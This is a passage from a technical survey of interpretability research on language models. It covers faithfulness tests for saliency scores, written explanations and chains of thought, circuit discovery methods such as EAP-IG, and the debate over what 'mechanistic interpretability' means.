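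- **Faithfulness.** The team masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded how far the model's performance fell. The score is the area under this curve.
- **Rationale consistency.** Two copies of a model, trained from different random starting points, read the same text. If their activations are similar, their saliency scores should be too. The measure is the rank correlation between the two kinds of difference.
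- **Dataset consistency.** This makes the same comparison between two texts read by one model.

Agreement with human rationales is a measure of plausibility, while the other four properties compare the scores with the model's own behaviour.

The experiments covered a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. One task was inference, which means deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. The others were judging the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. The table shows BERT's average over the five properties, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A gradient has one number for each dimension of a word's embedding, so the team combined these numbers by taking either the vector's length or their average.

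| Method | Inference | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Gradient, length | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient × embedding, length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient × embedding, average | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |

A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of model and task, and LIME came first in two. Gradient methods also did best on faithfulness alone, but their success depends on how the numbers are combined, since averaging lets positive and negative values cancel. LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling were better at indicating confidence, which makes sense because they measure how the output changes.

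The combined score is only a rough guide. On film reviews, random scores beat both occlusion and Shapley sampling. Averaging also hides a conflict between plausibility and faithfulness. Highlights for BERT agreed best with the human annotations, while the convolutional network had the highest faithfulness for seven of the nine method variants. A weakness of both the faithfulness score and the tests of Value Zeroing is that blanking out words produces text unlike anything the model normally reads.

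Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), used faithfulness, dataset consistency and confidence indication as extra training signals.

### Two tests for explanations in words

A written explanation can contain words that are not in the input, so researchers cannot test it simply by masking what it mentions. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposed two other tests. One of the paper's inference examples shows how both work. The premise describes people talking to each other outside a building, and the hypothesis is "The people are having a chat before going into the work building." The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat."

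The insertion test adds words to the input to find ones that change the prediction, then checks whether the new explanation mentions them. In an invented example, inserting "silent" before "chat" changes the answer to "contradiction". The explanation "A chat is not silent" would pass, and "The people are outside" would fail. The team found many similar insertions. In one case, adding "blue" to "A tall person in a suit" changed the answer from neutral to contradiction, but the model explained that a man is not a tall person and didn't mention "blue".

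The reconstruction test builds a new input from the reasons in the original explanation. Here the new premise is "People are talking" and the new hypothesis is "They are having a chat." If those reasons were enough to produce the original answer, the model should predict "neutral" again. It predicted "entailment", so the explanation failed the test.

To find insertions, the team trained a second network to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label, then used it to generate text that fits a different label. The team tried four candidates at each of four random positions, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Most explanations in the inference dataset follow a few templates, so for reconstruction the team could use a program to extract the two statements.

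The researchers applied the tests to versions of T5-base, a small transformer from Google. The versions differed in whether they used one network or two for the answer and explanation, and in whether they wrote the explanation for a particular label. The table gives failures as a percentage of all test examples. CoS-E contains common-sense questions with three options, and ComVE asks which of two sentences violates common sense.

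| Model | Inference, insertion | Inference, reconstruction | CoS-E, insertion | ComVE, insertion | ComVE, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no label | 34.6 | 7.7 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 36.9 |
| Two networks, no label | 35.6 | 9.7 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 22.7 |
| One network, label given | 31.1 | 7.8 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |
| Two networks, label given | 37.0 | 9.3 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 28.5 |

The low reconstruction figures for inference are partly due to the method, which could build a new input for only 39–45% of the examples. Of those, 17–24% failed the test. The team found no workable rule for reconstructing CoS-E inputs. The two tests also rank the models differently. A single network with access to the label has the fewest failures on every insertion test but the most on ComVE reconstruction.

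These figures don't measure how many explanations are unfaithful, because trying more insertions would find more failures. An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete, and an inserted word may change the answer by drawing the model's attention to some other word. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged these limits and added that a model with no failures might still give unfaithful explanations.

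### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank, at Heidelberg, made a more basic objection. Both tests change the input and then compare the model's answer with its explanation, without examining the computation that produced them. If a model produced answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happened to agree, it would pass every such test even though its explanations did not describe how it reached its answers. On this view, the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

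Researchers compared several faithfulness tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On the inference task, the share of one Llama 2 model's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored at or near 0% on some tests and 100% on others, because it mostly ignored the changes to its input. The tests are therefore not interchangeable, but some may still measure faithfulness, since different tests could detect different kinds of unfaithfulness.

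The objection applies mainly to explanations that pass the tests. If consistency is necessary for faithfulness, a real inconsistency is still evidence of an unfaithful explanation, and the Copenhagen tests were designed to find such cases. Comparing outputs is not enough to check an explanation meant to describe the model's internal mechanism, but changing the input is a direct way to check one that only has to name the parts of the input that affected the answer.

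### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure, CC-SHAP, that compares which input tokens the model relies on for its answer and for its explanation:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token j for the answer, by masking random sets of tokens and recording how the answer's probability changes.
2. Divide by the total size of all the values, so that rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
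4. Calculate the cosine between the two lists of contributions. It is 1 if they have the same proportions and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

Suppose the words "talking", "chat" and "work" contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to an answer. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If they contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it is 0.46.

When models explained their answers afterwards on the inference task, the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored higher than the base version (0.13 against −0.11), as did the chat version of Mistral 7B (0.18 against −0.08). The chat version of the largest Falcon model scored lower than its base version (0.01 against 0.10). The measure needs no specially edited inputs and varies little between runs, but it takes about four minutes per example.

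The objection also applies to CC-SHAP, as Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say. Shapley values are calculated by masking inputs and observing outputs, so they do not show how the model uses a token. CC-SHAP also does not assess the content of the explanation. If a model relied on "talking" and "chat" for both its answer and its explanation, its CC-SHAP score would be high even if the explanation was wrong about how the two words relate.

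### Using changes in probability

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and University College London, addressed two other weaknesses of the insertion test. A model can pass the test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Also, an insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

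Their version measures the total change in the probabilities P and Q that the model assigns to the labels before and after the insertion:

TVD = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this change and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model cannot raise its score by mentioning every inserted word. In one example, the premise describes four horses pulling a carriage and the hypothesis calls the horses scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise produced a change of 0.7, and the explanation mentioned "joyous", as a faithful explanation should.

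When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, its results depended heavily on the choice of score. ECQA is another set of common-sense questions.

| Dataset | Changed predictions with the word unmentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the original test and worst on the new one because its explanations repeat much of the question. The correlation is the better score, but it still compares outputs, so Parcalabescu and Frank classify it as another self-consistency test.

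Answering their objection more fully requires intervening inside the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a Copenhagen doctoral thesis, describes recent methods that change hidden states and compare the effects on the answer and the explanation. Researchers using these methods have to assume which hidden states matter. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead tests the faithfulness measures themselves. It edits models to create pairs of more and less faithful explanations, then checks whether each measure ranks them correctly.

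### Training models to be faithful

If the measures all detect the same property, training a model to improve on one should also improve its results on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. The team, from Copenhagen, Berlin and Groningen, used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

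Four of the six measures alter the chain of thought and record the change in the answer's probability. One cuts the chain short, one plants a mistake in it, one replaces it with meaningless symbols, and one rewords it. If the explanation is faithful, the answer should change in the first three cases and stay the same in the last. The fifth measure is CC-SHAP. The sixth changes the model's weights by training it to forget the knowledge in one reasoning step, then checks whether the answer changes.

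For each question, the team sampled several chains of thought and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to produce the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and tested the model on the other measures.

Training on one of the four alteration measures improved the forgetting score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the forgetting score improved the other five measures, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55. Training on one alteration measure improved another less often, in 96 of 144 cases, when chance alone would give about half. Training on planted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model does well on the first measure by being sensitive to changes and on the second by staying stable.

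The gains were also small, averaging 0.020 with preference training and 0.013 without it, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1. The team read the chains of thought and found that most of the gains that appeared on several alteration measures came from better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Before training, one model chose "a spa trip" as good for health, but its reasoning was that spas mainly offer beauty treatments and stress relief. After training, its reasoning used the supplied fact that rest is healthy. This improved self-consistency, as Parcalabescu and Frank would expect.

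The forgetting measure comes closer to meeting their objection, but it may partly reflect general damage to the model. Sun cites later work in which making a model forget irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially.

Her thesis also describes a conflict between faithfulness and usefulness. CLUE, a system from the Copenhagen group, explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain by pointing to where a claim and its evidence agree or conflict. A version that steers the model's attention towards these passages gave more faithful explanations, but people found a version that uses prompting more helpful. In a separate user study, 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, whether or not they received an explanation.

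### Which text the model used

The main obstacle for all these tests is that nobody knows the true explanation. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) avoided this obstacle by asking a narrower question, whether the model answered from memory or from text supplied in the prompt. For example, a model working from memory completes "Newport County A.F.C. is headquartered in" with "Newport". If the supplied text says the club is headquartered in Ankara and the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the text.

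The team tested four ways of highlighting words on four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The methods were feature ablation (which replaces one token at a time), integrated gradients, attention weights from the last layer, and a new method called MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that most raises the logit of the model's answer relative to the alternative, then highlights the tokens that this head attends to.

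To see how informative the highlights were, the team used the five highest scores to predict where the answer came from. With one conflicting text, feature ablation removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty and MechLight about 16.5%. Integrated gradients and attention weights removed only about 9%, although they had done well on the usual faithfulness tests. When the model had two texts to choose from, MechLight removed 24.9% and feature ablation 17.9%. Measuring description length with Voita and Titov's online code gave similar results.

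Even the best methods left most of the uncertainty unresolved. All four did worse on long texts and were biased towards one position. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the text closer to the question, while MechLight and attention weights favoured the earlier text. MechLight also had the advantage of knowing the alternative answer in advance, which it needs but would often lack in practice.

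*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Gothenburg, Seoul and Copenhagen, compared seven techniques for changing how models use supplied text, testing 11 models on relevant, conflicting and irrelevant texts. A model scored a point for following a relevant or conflicting text, and for keeping its original answer when the text was irrelevant. Most techniques did not work well on all three kinds of text. Many also did better on simple artificial facts than on realistic questions. The highlighting results come from artificial conflicts too, so they may not carry over to realistic questions. On questions about Wikipedia, however, fine-tuning made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model perform as well as an unmodified 32-billion-parameter one.

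### What reasoning models change

Current reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so this reasoning can cause the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation reflect the model's decision.

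Editing the reasoning is a natural test of causal faithfulness, but Parcalabescu and Frank object that it assumes the model needs the reasoning. If a model can answer from the question alone, it may ignore a planted mistake. This matters less for problems the model cannot solve without working through them. But a capable model may also notice and correct the mistake, so an unchanged answer would not show that the reasoning was irrelevant.

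Another common test adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the model's explanation mentions following it. Sun cites work suggesting that models sometimes leave this out because they have too little room to write out their reasoning, so an omission isn't necessarily a sign of unfaithfulness.

The Copenhagen results on chains of thought come from small models without special training for reasoning, and the methods will be hard to extend. CC-SHAP already required too much computation for Sun and colleagues to use it in training. The forgetting measure is unreliable for mathematics and code, where reasoning models are often used, because making a model forget a number or an operator in one step can disrupt unrelated calculations.

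## Circuits for grammatical and other tasks

Faithfulness is easier to measure for a circuit than for a written explanation, because researchers can disable the rest of the model and see how well the circuit does the task alone. Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and his co-authors made this their main test. They traced one circuit by hand in 2023, then developed a faster way to find them, and by 2025 were comparing circuits for grammar with circuits for reasoning.

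### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the year task that Ferrando and Voita later used to test information flow routes. Across 10,000 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small gave valid endings (here 33 to 99) a total probability that was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than that of invalid ones. The researchers found the components responsible by path patching, using activations from sentences whose first year ended in 01.

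The circuit has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to the "32" and carry it to the end of the sentence. The feed-forward blocks then raise the logits of later years. A neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of years up or down, so no single neuron can do this. The ten most important neurons in block 10 roughly do it together.

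When everything outside the circuit received signals from the 01 sentences, the difference fell only to 72.7 points, just under 90% of the original. The difference fell to −36.6 points when the circuit received those signals and the rest of the model ran normally. The same circuit recovered 88.9% of performance on price ranges. But GPT-2 also used the circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and the model wrongly predicted later years.

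### Scoring every connection at once

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges (connections from one component's output to another's input) would be slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead applies the attribution patching formula to every edge. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

Here zᵤ is u's output on the original sentence s, and z′ᵤ is its output on a corrupted sentence, such as one with "key" in place of "keys". L is the negative of the model's score on the task, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient with respect to v's input. EAP has the same weakness as attribution patching when L is flat at the original sentence.

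Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged the gradient over m inputs between the two sentences:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁^m ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))

In this formula, z and z′ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the two sentences. The model can process a vector halfway between the embeddings for "key" and "keys", even though no sentence corresponds to it. The method is called EAP-IG because the idea comes from integrated gradients.

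Suppose that corrupting the sentence changes an edge's activation from 2 to 0. At five points, from near the corrupted sentence to the original, the gradients are −0.9, −0.7, −0.3, −0.1 and 0. EAP uses only the gradient at the original sentence, so its score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, which makes the edge look irrelevant. EAP-IG uses the average of all five gradients, −0.4, so its score is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8.

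Five steps were enough in practice. Averaging the gradients at just the two ends worked about as well on five of the six tasks, so most of the gain seems to come from not relying on the original sentence alone.

### Calculating circuit faithfulness

To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the original sentence but replace the signal on every edge outside the circuit with the one from the corrupted sentence. They then compute

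circuit faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

where c is the task score with these replacements, b is the full model's score on the original sentences, and b′ is its score on the corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Values above 1 are possible if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

For subject-verb agreement, the task score is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of those that don't. GPT-2 small scores 0.16 on the original sentences and −0.16 on the corrupted ones. If a circuit scores 0.08, its faithfulness is (0.08 + 0.16) / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.75. A circuit with no preference between singular and plural would get 0.5, because the lower baseline is a model that prefers the wrong form. On Wang's name task, the two baselines are 3.80 and 0.03, so a circuit with no preference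 would get about 0. The same faithfulness score can therefore mean different things on different tasks.

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. EAP's largest failure was on agreement, where its circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. On the name task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching exceeded 0.8.

### Overlap without faithfulness

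Earlier studies had judged EAP by how many components of a hand-traced circuit it recovered, and it did well by that measure. But Hanna and colleagues tested the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in Wang's circuit and found that it had 0% faithfulness. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task had 51%.

This can happen because some edges matter much more than others. In the agreement task, EAP missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward block. A circuit is of little use without that edge, but leaving it out barely changes the overlap score because it is only one edge among hundreds.

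Overlap between tasks can also be misleading. One circuit named the country for a capital city, and another named the category for a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds". Their overlap, the share of their combined components found in both, was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. A symmetric measure such as overlap cannot capture this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it to do other tasks.

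### Grammar and reasoning in five models

Some neuroscientists argue that people have a language network, a set of brain regions that respond to words and grammar but not to arithmetic, music or computer code. Others dispute how separate these regions are. In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and his co-authors made a related distinction between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). They suggested that language models might improve in functional competence if they separated the two as the brain does.

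In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether ordinary training already produces this separation. They used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and ten main tasks:

| Type | Task | Example | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
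| Formal | Gendered pronouns | The heroine went home because | she |
| Formal | Negative polarity | The customer that the managers liked has | never (rather than "ever") |
| Formal | Word categories | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Formal | Plurals of invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | trults |
| Functional | Wang's name task | Alice and Bob went to the store. Then Alice gave a bottle of water to | Bob |
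| Functional | Tracking objects | The apple is in Box F, […] Box F contains the | apple |
| Functional | Coloured objects | […] an orange textbook, a red puzzle […] What color is the textbook? | orange |
| Functional | Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 to 99 |
| Functional | Capitals | France, whose capital, | Paris |

They also reversed the last task, asking for the country instead of the capital. For each model and task, they scored the edges with EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the smallest number of top-scoring edges that reached 85% faithfulness. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the coloured-objects circuit contained 3.00%.

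If models had a separate grammar network, formal circuits should overlap strongly with one another and perform one another's tasks, but they should not overlap strongly with functional circuits or perform functional tasks. The table gives the medians for different tasks.

| Pair of circuits | Overlap of edges | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
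| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The formal circuits shared few edges with one another, only slightly more than they shared with functional circuits, so by this measure there is no grammar network. The largest overlap, 0.43, was between the circuits for the two capitals tasks. The name, object-tracking and coloured-objects circuits had an average overlap of 0.27, perhaps because all three tasks involve keeping track of a situation.

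The functional tasks also come in sentences, so their circuits might have contained the grammar circuits, but they did not contain them as a whole. The team also tried two tasks without sentences, simple arithmetic such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating a random token. Their circuits had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks. Much of what the circuits shared was a "backbone" of feed-forward blocks. Every circuit included all of these blocks, and the connections common to all circuits ran mostly between them, throughout the depth of the model. Removing this backbone at least halved the size of each circuit but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

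Cross-task faithfulness gives some support for a separation between formal and functional tasks. When the team clustered the tasks by which circuits could do them, the five formal tasks grouped together, apart from the functional ones. This separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons than for circuits made of edges.

Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most. That seems right, but a median of 0.11 is very low. In a task like agreement, where the corrupted sentences reverse the model's preference, a circuit with that score would still favour the wrong verb. Clustering depends only on relative similarity, so tasks can form a group even if they have little in common. The evidence suggests that formal tasks share some machinery, but that machinery is far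 from a counterpart to the brain's proposed language network. The team also used only one faithfulness threshold, and a different one might change the results.

### Agreement circuits in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, compared how Gemma 2B handles subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. In their English sentences, a relative clause separates a subject such as "executive" from "has" or "have". The researchers patched in activations from sentences that differed only in the subject's number and measured the change in the verb's logits.

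In both languages, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any attention head at the last token. Its output varies mainly along a single direction, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's feed-forward block responds to this signal, raising the scores of plural verbs when its activation is positive and of singular verbs when it is negative. The feed-forward block in layer 17 contributed more in Spanish, so the two circuits were not identical.

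They then added the number direction from the English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones. This made verbs with singular subjects plural, and subtracting the direction made plural verbs singular. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction also weakened the model's preference for the correct Spanish verb, but fully reversed it only for plural subjects.

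The LSTMs that Lakretz's team studied also relied on very few parts for agreement, storing the subject's number in one or two units until the verb arrived. Gemma can instead retrieve the number through attention when needed. Each language had its own LSTM, so the LSTMs were similar across languages only in design, whereas Gemma uses the same head for both languages. Ablation showed that the English LSTM needed its number units. Patching and steering show that head 7 can change Gemma's verb, but not that Gemma needs this head, since it may have backups.

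In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison beyond English and Spanish, which are fairly closely related, to 29 languages and five model families. The team, from Harvard, Zaragoza, Boston and Toulon, had models complete prompts containing a verb, a request for its present tense and a final pronoun. For each language, they patched every attention head and recorded its effect, then correlated the resulting maps.

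The maps were more alike for two languages that both inflect verbs for person or number than for a pair in which only one does, such as Spanish and Chinese. English marks only the third-person singular, as in "she speaks", and its map became more like those of the inflecting languages in exactly these cases. Sharing between languages therefore depends at least partly on whether they require the same operation, not only on whether they are related.

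The important heads also divided their attention similarly across languages, with a similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence because the comparison used only three numbers (the shares of attention going to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and most of the attention went to the last category. The prompts also resemble a grammar exercise more than normal text, and the team excluded verbs that the models got wrong.

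### Circuits depend on the dataset

To find a circuit, researchers usually average each edge's score over a dataset they have built for the purpose. In May 2026, Rai, Geva and Yao showed what this average can hide in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding (remembering which object is in which box), and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Each circuit in the table contains 5% of the model's edges.

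| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both addition and entity binding well, although neither single-task circuit can do the other's task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% came from both single-task circuits, 15% only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 2% from neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

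A circuit found on one version of a task may not work on another. Rai and colleagues tested this by varying the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred to the other version. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one Qwen model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that version but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

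Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because the circuit for a harder version of a task may contain the circuit for an easier one. The clearest evidence for separate mechanisms within a task comes from the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. These pairs show that the problem is real, but not that it affects most published circuits.

To address this, they calculate edge scores for each example separately, cluster examples with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. This completely separated the tasks they had deliberately mixed. Four of the seven difficult pairs also divided clearly, with different circuits covering different versions. Where at least one circuit had transferred, clustering was not consistently better than dividing the examples at random. Any errors in the edge scores also affect the clusters, so the clusters are hypotheses that still need testing.

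Researchers can also test a circuit on inputs unlike those used to find it, as the greater-than study did. On number sequences such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", the original circuit recovered 67.8% of GPT-2's performance. Adding one feed-forward block and two heads raised this to 90.3%. The circuit's apparent boundary therefore depended on the dataset, but most of the circuit carried over to the new sequences.

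### Several circuits for the same task

A search can return different circuits even for a fixed task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study from the Technical University of Darmstadt, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model has to copy a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They divided the words into four frequency bands and added a control with words from all four. They ran the search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

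Circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and differed in structure, but circuits found on one frequency band generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands also left the computation intact. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits, so the structural differences between bands were weak evidence of different mechanisms.

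To check that the tests for interchangeable circuits could also detect circuits that differ, the Darmstadt team trained small transformers to follow two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. By switching off components, the team first confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. The interchangeability tests then detected the difference.

Together with Rai's, this result shows that one faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms and that several faithful circuits can carry out the same one. Testing each circuit on the other's examples helps with both problems, which supports the emphasis Hanna's group placed on cross-task faithfulness.

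It also weakens the overlap results in the study of grammar and reasoning. That study compared circuits for different tasks but did not report how much circuits for the same task overlap when the search is repeated on new examples. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the low overlap between formal tasks comes from different mechanisms and how much from variation in the search.

The search method also matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, at equal circuit sizes, EAP-IG recovered only 2–15% of the larger Pythia models' accuracy on the copying task, compared with 79–99% for ACDC, which removes edges one by one. They attributed this to EAP-IG keeping the highest-scoring edges even when these do not connect. The 2024 Amsterdam study avoided part of this problem by building each circuit backwards from the output, but the 2025 study took the highest-scoring edges, adding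 more until each circuit was 85% faithful. Its circuits therefore work, but they may be larger than necessary.

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues suggested that a circuit should be nearly unique if it is both faithful and complete. A complete circuit includes every component that affects the task, even those that reduce performance. They acknowledged that completeness is difficult to test. The Darmstadt team recommends a more practical option, which is to repeat the search and keep the edges that most runs select. The team also warns against a common shortcut in testing, which keeps every edge leaving a selected component instead of only the selected edges. This shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

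### Whether a circuit carries over to other models

A further objection is that each circuit describes only one trained model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so finding "the same circuit" in another model requires another basis for comparison. He proposes five: what the components do, when they develop in training, where they are in the model, how they interact with other components, and whether they occupy similar regions of weight or activation space.

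He tried two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia model, with nine versions of each trained from different random starting points. In all four sizes, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied more. The study measured only attention patterns in models of up to 410 million parameters, so it does not show that the heads have the same effect on the output.

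The agreement circuits in Gemma fit this way of comparing models. The head that carries the subject's grammatical number is head 7 of layer 13 in Gemma 2B, head 6 of layer 22 in Gemma 7B and head 3 of layer 19 in Gemma 2 2B. These heads do the same job, and each is roughly four-fifths of the way through its model. But all three models come from one company, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that other model families may work differently. Gidi's study found similarities between languages in all five model families it tested, but it compared languages only within each model, so it does not show whether different families use the same circuit.

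## Benchmarks, tools and aims shared with circuit research

By 2023, researchers in Amsterdam and Barcelona were looking for circuits, while circuit researchers were training probes. The two communities studied the same models with overlapping methods, but published in different places, often didn't know each other's work, and had some friction over a single word.

### What "mechanistic" means

Circuit researchers call their field "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four senses in which the term is used. The last column of the table gives, for each sense, an example it would exclude.

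| Sense | What it covers | Example left out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | A probe without an intervention |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | The number-agreement test alone |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the community that grew up around circuits | Lakretz's ablation of LSTM units |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | None |

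Lakretz's ablation study fits the narrow technical sense well, but not the narrow cultural one, which depends on who the authors are.

Some researchers use an even stricter technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone don't meet it, because they don't explain how the model recognises that a text repeats. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires that an explanation cover the whole process and that evidence could prove it wrong.

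According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier. Circuit analysis differed sharply from earlier work on image models, but when circuit researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had similar goals and its own workshop. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, partly because some feared that their findings would speed up dangerous AI, so many language researchers did not know about their work.

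The language researchers complained that the newcomers ignored their work. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one paper failed "to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Popular guides began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. In one of these guides, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 study, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

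Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community. Saphra did her LSTM research at Edinburgh, and Wiegreffe co-wrote the reply to *Attention is not Explanation*. But they credit the circuit researchers with advances. Earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. The circuit researchers also developed a way to split a transformer's output into a sum of contributions from its parts, which Ferrando's methods later built on.

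Their case is stronger for these decompositions than for interventions. Giulianelli's team corrected an LSTM's hidden states in 2018, and Lakretz's team removed units in 2019. The complaint of neglect is also too broad if it covers everyone, since the main paper on induction heads cites Voita's study of attention heads.

### The case for philosophy

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses "mechanistic" broadly enough to include the older language research. The team, mostly philosophers and computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, argues that several of the field's open problems are partly conceptual.

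One question is how to divide a network into parts. Researchers often look for its "true" features, and worry when sparse autoencoders of different sizes split the same hidden states into coarser or finer ones. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the model, and different purposes may call for different decompositions.

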